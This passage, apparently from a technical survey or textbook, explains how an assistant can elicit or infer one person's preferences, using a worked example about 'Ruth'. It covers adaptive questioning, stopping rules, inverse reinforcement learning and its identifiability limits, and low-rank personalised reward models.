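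Before any questions, each of the six agencies has an expected utility of only 0.35, so the assistant would choose the suburb. If it learns that she loves one particular district, the best agency's expected utility rises to 0.725, still below the suburb's 0.75. If it learns that she dislikes that district, the figure is only 0.50. No single answer changes the decision, so every question has a value of zero, and an assistant that looks one question ahead asks nothing. Yet two or three questions would identify her pair of districts and raise the utility to 0.95. They are well worth asking, since each question in Boutilier's example reduces utility by only 0.02.

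His solution was to treat elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a framework for planning when some of the facts are hidden. The hidden fact is the person's utility function. At each stage the program can ask a question, which has a cost and produces a possibly mistaken answer, or make a final decision, which ends the process. Leaving out a discount for delay, the value V of a posterior P is the larger of two quantities:

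V(P) = max { expected utility of the best decision now, best over questions q of [ −cost(q) + Σ Pr(answer) × V(P after that answer) ] }

V appears on both sides of the formula, so the formula takes account of later questions as well as the next one. This also makes the problem hard to solve. With 100 possible yes-or-no questions, looking one step ahead requires calculating 200 updated posteriors, and looking three steps ahead requires 8 million. Boutilier approximated V with a quadratic function, which took more than three hours to fit for a problem with four outcomes on a computer of the time. Errors in the approximation still often made the program loop or ask pointless questions. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) calls the best policy "very difficult to compute" and looks only one step ahead, as does most later work.

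Looking one step ahead is safer with information gain than with value of information. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that choosing the most informative question each time yields at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence, if the program may ask roughly three times as many questions. In the city with six districts, asking about any one district has an expected gain of 0.92 bits, so an assistant that used information gain would start asking. A practical compromise is to use value of information until it reaches zero for every question, then switch to information gain if a wrong decision would still be serious.

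### Representing what Ruth might want

Real preferences have far more than two or three possibilities, so a program needs a compact way to store the posterior. One way is to use particles, each a complete guess at the person's weights. After an answer, the program multiplies each particle's probability by the chance of that answer if the particle were right. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to those probabilities. *QUIVER* (2026) scores a question by simulating answers from the particles and averaging the drop in entropy. Particles can represent any shape of posterior, but they cover the possibilities thinly when there are many weights. Thirty weights that are each either high or low have about a billion combinations, and the program can't find Ruth's true weights if no particle is near them, whatever she answers.

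A Gaussian process does not assume a fixed formula for utility, so it suits attributes that interact in unknown ways. It treats the utilities of similar options as correlated. If Ruth likes a job at $82,000 with a 15-minute commute, the program predicts that she will like one at $83,000 with a 16-minute commute. Its predictions have error bars, which are wider for options unlike any she has judged. With many attributes, however, few options are similar on all of them. The usual calculation also takes about eight times as long whenever the number of answers doubles.

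For minimax regret, the program needs only the set of weights consistent with every answer so far. In an additive model, each choice between two options gives a linear inequality, so the possible weights form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. When Ruth chooses the clinic, the program rules out all the weights that would put the hospital ahead. This is easy to compute, but a mistaken answer can permanently rule out her true weights.

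### When to stop

Computerised adaptive testing, which many exam boards and health researchers use, stops when the standard error of a person's estimated score falls below a chosen limit. Researchers first collect many people's answers to a large bank of questions, to find out how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates people with different scores. During the test, a program re-estimates the person's score after each answer and presents the question that is most informative at that score.

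In the usual logistic model, an answer gives a² × p × (1 − p) units of information, where p is the chance of a yes and a is the question's sharpness. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A question with a = 2 gives at most 1 unit, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes at least 12 such questions if people's scores have a standard deviation of 1. The same rule could work for Ruth's values, but the assistant would need dozens of tested statements about each value, and the PVQ-RR, the questionnaire she filled in earlier, has three for each.

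A test that stops only when it reaches a fixed standard error can be longer than the decision requires. If Ruth's estimated rate were $400 a minute with a standard error of $37, further questions would be very unlikely to bring it below the $229 at which her two jobs are equally good. If her rate were $235, the assistant would need many more answers to be sure that the clinic is better, but the clinic would be better by only $225 a year.

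Value of information lets the assistant compare a question's benefit directly with its cost. Both *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) and *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) suggest it as a stopping rule. At the hospital's salary, thirty seconds of Ruth's time is worth about 36 cents, so a question worth $550 is worth asking, and a question about which sandwich to order probably isn't. Bıyık and colleagues similarly stop when no question's information gain exceeds its cost, but someone must decide how many bits a minute of Ruth's time is worth.

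Some types of question can also take more effort to answer than others. *QUIVER* chooses between asking people to compare two options and asking them to adjust one option until the two are equally good. It treats an adjustment as taking 1.15 times as much effort as a comparison, so it asks for an adjustment only if the answer should provide at least 15% more information.

In the city with six districts, a rule based on the value of a single question would stop immediately. Chajewska and colleagues avoid this by calculating the expected loss from deciding now. Their program draws many possible utility functions from the posterior, finds the best decision for each, and averages how much worse the current recommendation would be. In the city, the average loss is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, so there is still something worth learning. In their tests, the predicted loss was usually higher than the real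 loss, so the program tended to ask too many questions.

Viappiani and Boutilier point out that the person can also decide when to stop. If every question is a choice among good recommendations, Ruth can stop whenever she sees one she likes and take it.

### A single unknown number

Adaptive questioning needs very few answers when only one number is unknown. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, studied how much someone cares about the worst-off group compared with the average. They score the total harm of an outcome as

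M = (Σ w × sᵖ)^(1/p)

where s is the harm to each group, w is the group's weight and p is the unknown number. When p is 1, M is the average harm. As p grows, the worst-off group counts for more, and at infinity nothing else matters.

Suppose Ruth is choosing between two charities that work with the same two equally large groups. One would leave both groups with a harm of 6, and the other would leave them with harms of 2 and 9. If p is 1, she prefers the unequal result, because its average is 5.5. If p is 2, the unequal result scores 6.5, so she prefers the equal one. The switch comes at about 1.44, so her choice shows which side of 1.44 her p is on. The program then writes a new pair whose switch point splits the remaining range in half.

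Each answer halves the range of possible scores, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Becquey and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. In their experiments, the program needed 10 questions or fewer on average, and never more than 25, to find the score to within 0.0001.

The method assumes that the groups' weights are already known, and it was tested on four language models instead of people. In a disaster-relief scenario, the models ended up near the average-harm view when the search started at p = 1, but put more weight on the worst-off when it started at infinity. After ten questions, the answer was precise but depended on the starting point. If people behave the same way, the assistant should run the search from both ends and compare the results.

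### How adaptive questioning goes wrong

If the assistant underestimates how often Ruth makes mistakes, it becomes too confident. Suppose it thinks she answers correctly 95% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, and it asks three questions to decide between two rates. There is a 22% chance that at least two of the three answers will be wrong, and the assistant will then be at least 95% sure of the wrong rate. It can check for this by comparing its predictions with her answers. If it predicts answers with 95% confidence and is right only 70% of the time, it should assume she makes mistakes more often. It can also repeat a few questions in different words to see how often she changes her mind.

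An early mistaken answer can confine later questions to a range that excludes the person's true value. Suppose Ruth's rate is $250 a minute and the assistant searches between $0 and $400 by halving the range. It asks whether a minute is worth more than $200, and she says no by mistake. It then asks about $100, $150 and $175. She says "more" each time, and the estimate rises to just under $200. The assistant recommends the hospital, although at $250 she should take the clinic.

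A long run of answers in the same direction suggests that this has happened. The programs of Boutilier and colleagues never ask a question that could contradict an earlier answer, so a user could not correct a mistake. A posterior that allows for errors can recover. If $150 and $250 were the only candidates, both equally likely, and Ruth made mistakes 10% of the time, the wrong answer would cut the probability of $250 to 10%, and two correct answers would then raise it to 90%.

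Adaptive questions can also make a wrong model's predictions worse. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem by fitting a straight line to data from a curve. A line fitted to data from the whole range is a reasonable compromise, but a line fitted to data from only one part fits well there and badly elsewhere. A program that picks the most informative questions often concentrates on one part of the range, and in the paper's simulations the resulting errors grew as the model moved further from the truth.

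Ruth's curved value for salary could cause the same problem, because it means she would give up more salary for the shorter commute when she earns more. An assistant that assumed a constant rate and asked only about well-paid jobs would overestimate what she would give up at a low salary. Sloman and colleagues found that assuming more noise reduced the bias. The assistant could also pick some questions at random from the decisions it expects to face, and check whether the model predicts those answers as well as it predicts the others.

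The questions that look most informative can be the hardest to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. If it only aims to rule out half of the possible speeds, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and nobody can tell the difference. They proved that this approach, called volume removal, gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options.

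Expected information gain avoids this if the model of mistakes is realistic, because it also equals the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were known. Suppose again that the assistant has narrowed Ruth's rate to $200 or $300 a minute, and it asks whether she would give up $500 a year to save two minutes. The price is $250 a minute, as in the 35-minute question, but the two options now differ in value by only $100 at either rate. She would say yes 52% of the time at $300 and 48% of the time at $200, so the expected gain is about 0.001 bits instead of 0.28. If the assistant's model made mistakes equally likely on every question, the two questions would have the same expected gain.

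People can also skip a question that is too much work. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, simulated surveys in which each question asked people to pick a favourite from some of seven products. They scored each question by multiplying its information gain by the chance of getting an answer, estimated from the questions people had skipped. Compared with random questions, this method made the squared error about 10% lower after 100 questions, while using information gain alone made it 16% higher. The study estimated the preferences of a population, so the figures may not apply to one person.

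Seven products allow 120 such questions and 20 allow more than a million, so a program with many options can score only a sample of the possible questions. Fukuda and Inoue's program did about as well scoring 80 of the 120 as scoring all of them. The time it takes to choose a question is therefore less of a limit than Ruth's willingness to answer it.

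## Inferring preferences from behaviour

Ruth has already made thousands of choices, and her records show which apartments she has rented, which shifts she has worked and which way she drives home. Learning from these records takes none of her time, but actions are harder to interpret than answers because people often do one thing for the sake of another. Suppose Ruth works every weekend for three months to save for a deposit, then stops once she has it. She may well dislike weekend work, but a choice model that treated each weekend separately would count it as something she likes.

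Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goals that would make a whole sequence of actions sensible, given what each action leads to. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem for control engineering in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in 2000. Economists had been working on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

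### States, actions and rewards

Both fields describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process. Suppose Ruth decides once a year whether to move. The state is where she lives at the start of the year, either by the station or in the garden apartment. Her actions are staying and moving. Transition probabilities give the chance of ending up in each state after each action, and here moving always works. The reward is a number for how good an action in a given state is for her that year. Say the reward is 1 for a year that starts in the garden apartment and 0 for a year that starts by the station, minus 5 if she moves.

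The discount factor, γ, is how much a reward counts if it comes a year later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 next year and 0.81 the year after. Living in the garden apartment permanently is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and moving there from the station is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. Putting off the move for a year is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so Ruth should move now, although her reward this year will be −5.

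A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for the best policy for a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that explains a person's actions. An assistant could skip the reward and copy what Ruth does, which is called imitation learning. But copying gives it little guidance when her circumstances change, whereas the right reward lets it work out a new plan.

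### Fitting a reward to a hundred drives home

Early methods looked for a reward under which the person's actions beat every alternative by a clear margin. That works poorly for real people, who are inconsistent and care about things that the model leaves out. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy method in 2008. Among all the policies that match the person's behaviour on average, it picks the most random one, so that it assumes no more regularity than the records show. The result is a softmax policy, which for two actions is the Bradley-Terry model with later consequences included in the scores:

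Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Here r is the reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, Q is the value of an action, including what follows, and V is the value of being in a state.

Suppose the assistant has records of 100 of Ruth's drives home from work. At the first junction, she can take the highway or drive into town, which takes 5 minutes. In town, she can take the main street or the river road.

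| Route | Total time | Ruth's trips | First prediction | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 20 minutes | 40 | 74 | 40 |
| Main street | 25 minutes | 40 | 17 | 40 |
| River road | 27 minutes | 20 | 9 | 20 |

The reward has two unknown weights, one for each minute of driving and one for using the highway. The assistant starts with a guess of −0.3 a minute and 0 for the highway, and ignores discounting because the trip is short. It then repeats three steps:

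1. Work backwards from home. From town, the main street is worth −0.3 × 20 = −6 and the river road −6.6, so being in town is worth log(e^−6 + e^−6.6) = −5.56. The 5 minutes it takes to get there bring this down to −7.06. The highway is worth −6.
2. Work forwards from the junction. The softmax formula gives the highway a 74% chance, and the average predicted trip takes 21.5 minutes.
3. Compare the predictions with the records. Ruth took the highway on only 40% of trips, so the assistant lowers the highway's weight. Her average trip took 23.4 minutes, longer than predicted, so it also moves the weight on minutes a little towards zero.

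When the averages match, the weights are −0.347 per minute and −1.73 for the highway. Dividing the second by the first shows that Ruth treats the highway as if it took 5 minutes longer than it does, with a 95% margin of about 1.3 minutes either way.

Economists get the same formula from a different assumption. In dynamic discrete choice, Ruth always takes the best route given everything she knows, but she knows things the analyst does not, such as whether she needs to stop for milk. If the effects of these unseen reasons follow a bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution, her choices look random to the analyst and have exactly the softmax probabilities. Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood then gives the same answer as matching the averages.

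We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but the difference matters to an assistant. It should leave Ruth alone if she took the river road for a good reason, whereas she might welcome a reminder if she took it by mistake.

### A reward for every road

The largest application that Rawat and Rust cite is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) measures quality as the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 43% to 50%, a relative gain of about 16%. For two-wheelers, tested in a smaller set of cities, it rose from 45% to 56%, a relative gain of 24%.

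The model treats each of 200 million road segments as a state. Solving the planning problem again after every change to the weights would be too slow, so the researchers split the world into regions and fitted each one separately. They also used the softmax for only a limited number of steps, then switched to an ordinary search for the single best route. They could store the learned reward for each segment and use it for trips to any destination, whereas a policy would have needed separate instructions for each destination.

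These rewards describe drivers in a region, not any one driver, and even the improved model missed half of the routes. Route planning is also an unusually easy case, because the map shows where each road leads and the model only has to predict more trips on the same network. It can do that well even if its reward doesn't match what drivers care about.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Even unlimited records of Ruth's behaviour would not determine a unique reward. Under the softmax formula, her choices depend only on the differences between the Q values in each state. With two actions in each of two states, her moves between apartments provide two independent probabilities, but the reward has four unknown numbers. In general, the unknowns outnumber the independent probabilities by one for every state.

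Potential shaping produces all the rewards that fit equally well, if the analyst knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities. It gives each state an arbitrary number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 0 for the station apartment and 10 for the garden apartment. Ruth's reward for moving to the garden becomes −5 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 4, and her reward for staying there becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

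| Where Ruth lives | What she does | If she likes living with a garden | If she likes moving to the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Stays | 0 | 0 |
| Station | Moves | −5 | +4 |
| Garden | Stays | +1 | 0 |
| Garden | Moves | −4 | −14 |

In one account, Ruth enjoys living in the garden apartment and dislikes moving. In the other, she gets nothing from living there, but loves moving in and would hate to move out. In both, moving from the station is better than staying by 0.4, and staying in the garden apartment is better than leaving by 10.4. The two accounts also predict the same choices if she chooses by the softmax formula.

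The two accounts lead to different advice when the rules change. Suppose the garden apartment is available for only one year, after which the landlord will pay for Ruth to move back to the station. If she likes living with a garden, moving is worth −5 + 0.9 × 1 = −4.1 and she should refuse. If she likes moving in, it is worth 4 and she should accept. An assistant that had learned the wrong account could give her the wrong advice even if it had predicted all her past moves perfectly.

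### Preferences and mistakes

So far the assistant has assumed that Ruth is trying to get what she wants and mostly succeeds. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It splits a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. It proves that any reward can explain any behaviour if it comes with a suitable planner.

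A perfect maximiser of a reward function R acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R. Ruth's move to the garden apartment fits the theory that she wants a garden and chooses well. It fits equally well with the theory that she hates gardens and always chooses what she likes least, or that she has no preferences and acts out of habit. Seeing her in more situations doesn't help, because the perfect minimiser would match the maximiser in those too.

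Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not resolve this ambiguity. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra characters of code, so the theory that Ruth always defeats herself is about as simple as the sensible one. The theory that she has no preferences is simpler than any realistic account of her, because a realistic account would need a long list of human biases.

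They conclude that the assistant needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. An assistant can safely rule out, for example, the theory that Ruth is always trying to make herself miserable.

Ordinary weaknesses are harder to distinguish from preferences. If someone pays for a gym but hasn't gone since February, she may want to exercise and keep putting it off, or she may have lost interest and forgotten to cancel. The records are the same in both cases, but she would want a reminder in the first and a cancellation in the second. An assistant can ask her which it is, if it is willing to assume her answer is sincere.

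### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Even a sensible model of how Ruth makes decisions will be wrong in places. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out how such errors affect the inferred reward. They measured the error in that reward on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the inferred reward ranks every policy as the true reward does, at 0.5 the two rankings are roughly unrelated, and at 1 they are opposite.

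Misjudging how noisy a person's choices are adds no error on this scale, because it does not change the ranking. But if the analyst has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

A small error in a person's assumed discount factor can reverse the advice an assistant gives. Suppose Ruth can start a new job now or take a year-long course first. In one account of her preferences, the course is worth 10 and has no later effect. In another, it is worth 910 but makes the following year worse by 1,000. If her discount factor is 0.9, the second account also comes to 910 − 900 = 10, so we cannot tell from her choices which is right. An assistant that used the second account with a factor of 0.95 would get 910 − 950 = −40 and tell her to skip the course. With larger offsetting amounts, an even smaller error would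 reverse the advice.

This is a worst case, and few people have preferences like those in the second account. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance might help, as long as this doesn't also rule out the true reward. But estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an assistant is bound to get Ruth's discount factor somewhat wrong.

Mistakes about Ruth's circumstances can distort the inferred preferences even when her preferences are ordinary. If the highway actually takes 25 minutes when she drives home, it is no faster than the main street, and her even split between the two shows no dislike of the highway. If the travel times are right but roadworks closed the highway on 40 of the 100 days, then she took it on 40 of the 60 days when she could, and her dislike of it is worth less than 2 minutes instead of 5. Both corrections fall outside the 1.3-minute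 margin, which allows only for chance. Recording more trips would have narrowed the margin without exposing either mistake.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that errors about which options a person had can be catastrophic. The assistant should therefore record the options Ruth had each time, as well as the one she chose.

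### Extra evidence and extra assumptions

If the assistant sees Ruth decide under different rules, it can rule out some of the rewards that shaping leaves open. Her answer to the one-year lease, for example, would show whether she likes the garden or the move. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant. But the assistant has to wait for Ruth's circumstances to change, and her preferences may change too. It still has to assume something about her mistakes.

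Economists more often fix the reward of one action in every state. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, Peter Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story was worth 0, which let them separate readers' enjoyment of a chapter from their hopes for the next one. That assumption seems reasonable for readers who can simply stop. But if Ruth's assistant assumed that staying put was worth 0 in both apartments, it would arrive at the mistaken account in which she likes moving but gets nothing from the garden.

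A good check on inferred preferences is to predict what people will do after a change and then see whether they do it. Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues' model and an earlier one by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin both passed such a test, each using data from a control group to predict accurately how a field experiment would change behaviour. A program that only has to predict more of the same behaviour is not tested this way.

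Another approach is to build known human limitations into the model. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled people as planning further ahead in some situations than in others. They fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On rounds not used for fitting, it predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. Better prediction does not show that the inferred reward is closer to what people wanted, and the new model's reward was similar to the standard one.

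Researchers can also try to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the biases and the reward in separate steps, but they ran into serious practical difficulties. Learning both at once from the same actions raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

### People who are learning or teaching

Some of Ruth's mistakes come from inexperience. If she has just moved to a new city, she may try several routes before settling on one, and a standard method would treat the early trips as evidence of what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from someone still learning.

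Suppose first that the observer knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn the person's best action in each situation, but in general nothing about how the other actions rank. Someone who always takes the highway may hate the other routes or find them just as good.

Inference is more likely to succeed if the person settles into softmax choices, choosing better options more often but still sometimes choosing worse ones. How often they choose each of the worse options then shows how they rank them, and the influence of early mistakes fades as records accumulate. This result depends on the softmax assumption, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real people with limited reasoning don't fully satisfy it.

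Several people's imperfect attempts at the same task can also help narrow down what they value. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward under which each person comes within a stated amount of the best possible result. Each new person can shrink this set but never enlarge it. However, someone has to supply the amounts, and one that is too small can exclude the true reward. The method also assumes that everyone has the same goal, which is more plausible for pharmacists filling prescriptions than for people choosing apartments.

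All of these methods assume that Ruth acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) instead describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Both therefore benefit if the person teaches the robot about the reward. If Ruth knows that her assistant is watching, she might drive along the river when she is in a hurry, to show how much she likes the view. She accepts a slightly worse trip to get better recommendations later, and an assistant that understands this will learn more from the trip than one that treats it as ordinary.

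Finding the best strategy for both players means solving a POMDP, the kind of planning problem that made it hard to look several questions ahead. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and no longer required the person to be perfectly rational. In its larger problems, the simulated person did teach, and the robot obtained more reward for the person by interpreting the actions as teaching.

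People may find it hard to teach this way. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a good teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so it may be easier just to do the task well. If the assistant thinks Ruth is teaching when she is only driving home, it will read too much into how she drives.

### One model for actions, corrections and answers

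An assistant that acts for Ruth will also see how she responds to it. She may cancel a booking, change a route or turn the assistant off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these responses as choices, often implicit ones, that a person is more likely to make when they serve her reward better. The comparisons that developers use to train reward models for language models fit the same scheme.

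Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that Ruth doesn't mind the highway and that she dislikes it as much as 5 extra minutes. It directs her onto the highway, but she takes the main street. Using the weight of −0.347 a minute from her earlier trips, she would do this 15% of the time if she didn't mind the highway and 50% of the time if she disliked it. The probability that she dislikes it therefore rises to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15) = 77%. If the assistant later asks which route she prefers and she picks the main street, the probability rises to 92% by the same calculation.

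The assistant can therefore combine a correction and an answer without a separate theory for each. It still has to work out which options Ruth was choosing between. If she left the highway to buy gas, her correction is not evidence of whether she likes the road. The assistant should also estimate the reliability of each kind of evidence separately, since she may answer a question on her phone less carefully than she makes a booking.

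### Choices Ruth has never faced

Behaviour reveals only how a person resolved the trade-offs they faced, under the constraints at the time. Ruth's rental history shows how she chose among apartments she could afford, not how much she would pay for a garden if she earned twice as much.

Rawat and Rust describe a result by Enoch Kang and colleagues that several popular methods do not determine the value of actions outside the recorded behaviour. A program will still produce a number for these actions, but that number comes from the program's assumptions. More data about familiar decisions does not fill these gaps.

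Adding more areas of life also makes the planning problem much larger. If ten aspects of Ruth's situation, such as her savings, her health and where she lives, each have ten levels, there are 10 billion possible states. Neural networks can estimate values for states that nobody has visited, but the estimates depend on the assumption that these states resemble ones in the records.

Behaviour is therefore most useful for small decisions that Ruth makes often, such as routes, groceries and appointment times.

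## Filling gaps with other people's answers

Ruth has never had to choose between a permanent job and caring for a sick parent, but thousands of other people have. If people who share her other preferences tend to agree about this choice, her assistant can use their answers to predict hers. Hierarchical Bayes also used other people's answers when it pulled her exchange rate towards other pharmacists' average. The methods in this section also use correlations between answers, so an answer about work can help predict one about housing.

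### One model for everyone

The simplest way to use other people's answers is to ignore who gave them. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this approach in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared pairs of short clips of a program playing a video game or controlling a simulated robot. A neural network called a reward model learned to score each step of a clip. The Bradley-Terry model, as described in *B-Pref* (2021), converts the two clips' total scores into the probability that a person would choose each one. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made get a high probability. Labelling 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 of work at the US minimum wage. Developers later trained reward models on comparisons of language models' answers, usually pooled from many people.

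Pooling fails when people want opposite things. Suppose Ruth always chooses an apartment on a quiet street and Leo always chooses one on a lively street. If they answer 50 questions each, quiet streets win half the time, so the best-fitting scores for quiet and lively streets are equal. The shared model gives each of them a 50% chance of choosing either street, although both are perfectly predictable. If 70 out of 100 people choose like Ruth and the rest like Leo, the model scores quiet streets 0.85 higher and recommends them to everyone, which is always wrong for Leo.

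In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated two types of user. One type chose the more helpful of two AI answers, and the other chose the more honest. The researchers kept only the pairs of answers on which the two types disagreed. A model shared by all users predicted 49.8% of the choices correctly, no better than guessing, while a model that first saw a few of the user's other choices predicted 74.8%.

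People disagree about some questions much more than others. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) asked 21 people whether a character in an apple-picking game was behaving respectfully. A network trained on everyone's answers scored 48%, where guessing would score 50%. Separate networks for each person averaged 59%, although each learned from only 30 answers instead of 630. In a second study, nine people agreed more about whom a self-driving car should spare. A pooled network that learned from pictures of those scenarios scored 77%, compared with 67% for individual networks. Pooling made little difference to a simpler network that learned from a list of each scenario's features.

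### A few shared dimensions

A low-rank model combines the advantages of both approaches. It learns a few dimensions from everyone's answers, and how much each person cares about each dimension from that person's own:

u_i(x) = Σ_k w_ik r_k(x)

Here r_k(x), which is the same for everyone, is option x's score on dimension k, and w_ik is person i's weight on that dimension. This model is like the additive model for Ruth's jobs, except that a program finds the dimensions instead of an analyst listing attributes. A person's weights form a latent profile, a short list of numbers that represents their preferences.

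Scoring 1,000 options separately for each of 10,000 people would require 10 million numbers. A model with two shared dimensions uses only 22,000, two for each person and two for each option. Each new person adds two more, however many options there are.

Suppose the assistant has learned two dimensions from other people's answers. Options at one end of the first are stable, and options at one end of the second help others. The assistant then asks Ruth three questions, each a choice between two options. The table shows how much closer her chosen option was to each of these ends than the option she rejected.

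| Ruth's choice | Stability | Helping others |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent contract over a better-paid temporary one | +2 | 0 |
| Covering a colleague's shift over a free evening | 0 | +2 |
| Keeping $1,000 in savings over lending it to a cousin | +1 | −1 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that people's weights on each dimension follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The assistant looks for weights that are fairly likely under this curve and also make Ruth's answers likely. It does this by maximising the log of the answers' probability minus half the sum of the squared weights. This gives weights of 0.75 for stability and 0.31 for helping others.

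We can check this by hand. With these weights, the model gives Ruth's three answers probabilities of 82%, 65% and 61%. At the maximum, each weight equals the sum of the differences in its column after each difference is multiplied by the probability the model gave to the answer Ruth did not choose. This sum is 2 × 0.18 + 1 × 0.39 = 0.75 for stability and 2 × 0.35 − 1 × 0.39 = 0.31 for helping others.

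The assistant can now predict choices in domains it has not asked about.

| Possible choice | Stability | Helping others | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long lease over a cheaper monthly one | +2 | 0 | 82% |
| A safe community bond over shares in a start-up | +1 | +1 | 74% |
| Giving up a permanent contract to live with her mother for three months | −2 | +2 | 29% |

Three answers give only a rough estimate of Ruth's weights. The standard errors have fallen from 1 to about 0.7, so her weight on stability could still be zero. If the assistant allows for this uncertainty, its prediction about the lease falls from 82% to about 75%.

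### Learning the dimensions

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-rank method called PReF. It starts with a table that has a row for each person, a column for each pair of options, and a 1 or 0 for each choice. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones, one holding the people's weights and the other the options' scores. PReF then adjusts both to make the recorded choices more probable. When the researchers started from random numbers instead, the results varied much more from run to run.

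The program does not label the dimensions, and different mixtures of them would give the same predictions if everyone's weights were adjusted to match. To interpret the dimensions, Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the AI answers that scored highest and lowest on each one. GPT-4's labels included "Informal vs. Formal".

A neural network calculates the scores from an option's text, so the model can score options that nobody has judged, such as the apartment listed this morning. This works as long as the apartment's description mentions what matters to Ruth.

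PReF needs several people to judge the same pairs. PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, lacks this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues added judgements by language models playing the participants. In tests on this data with 40 answers from each new person, using more than six dimensions helped little.

For each question, PReF also picks the pair of answers for which its prediction is most uncertain. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In a test with 28 volunteers, PReF learned each person's weights from 15 choices between AI answers. In another 15 choices, the volunteers preferred a personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time (95% interval: 57% to 77%). The dimensions came entirely from simulated users, but they carried over to real people, at least for the style of AI answers.

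In a separate test with a language model as judge, answers that followed PRISM participants' own written instructions beat the AI's standard answers 62% of the time. PReF's answers beat the standard ones 77% of the time after five choices. Choices also worked better than written instructions in the study of money lotteries, though by a smaller margin.

### Other ways to describe a person

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum as PReF but requires the weights to be positive and add up to 1. Ruth's profile is then a mixture of a few basic sets of preferences. Because weights can't be negative, the model needs separate dimensions for loving quiet streets and loving lively ones. LoRe starts from an existing reward model's representation of each answer and does not need people to judge the same pairs.

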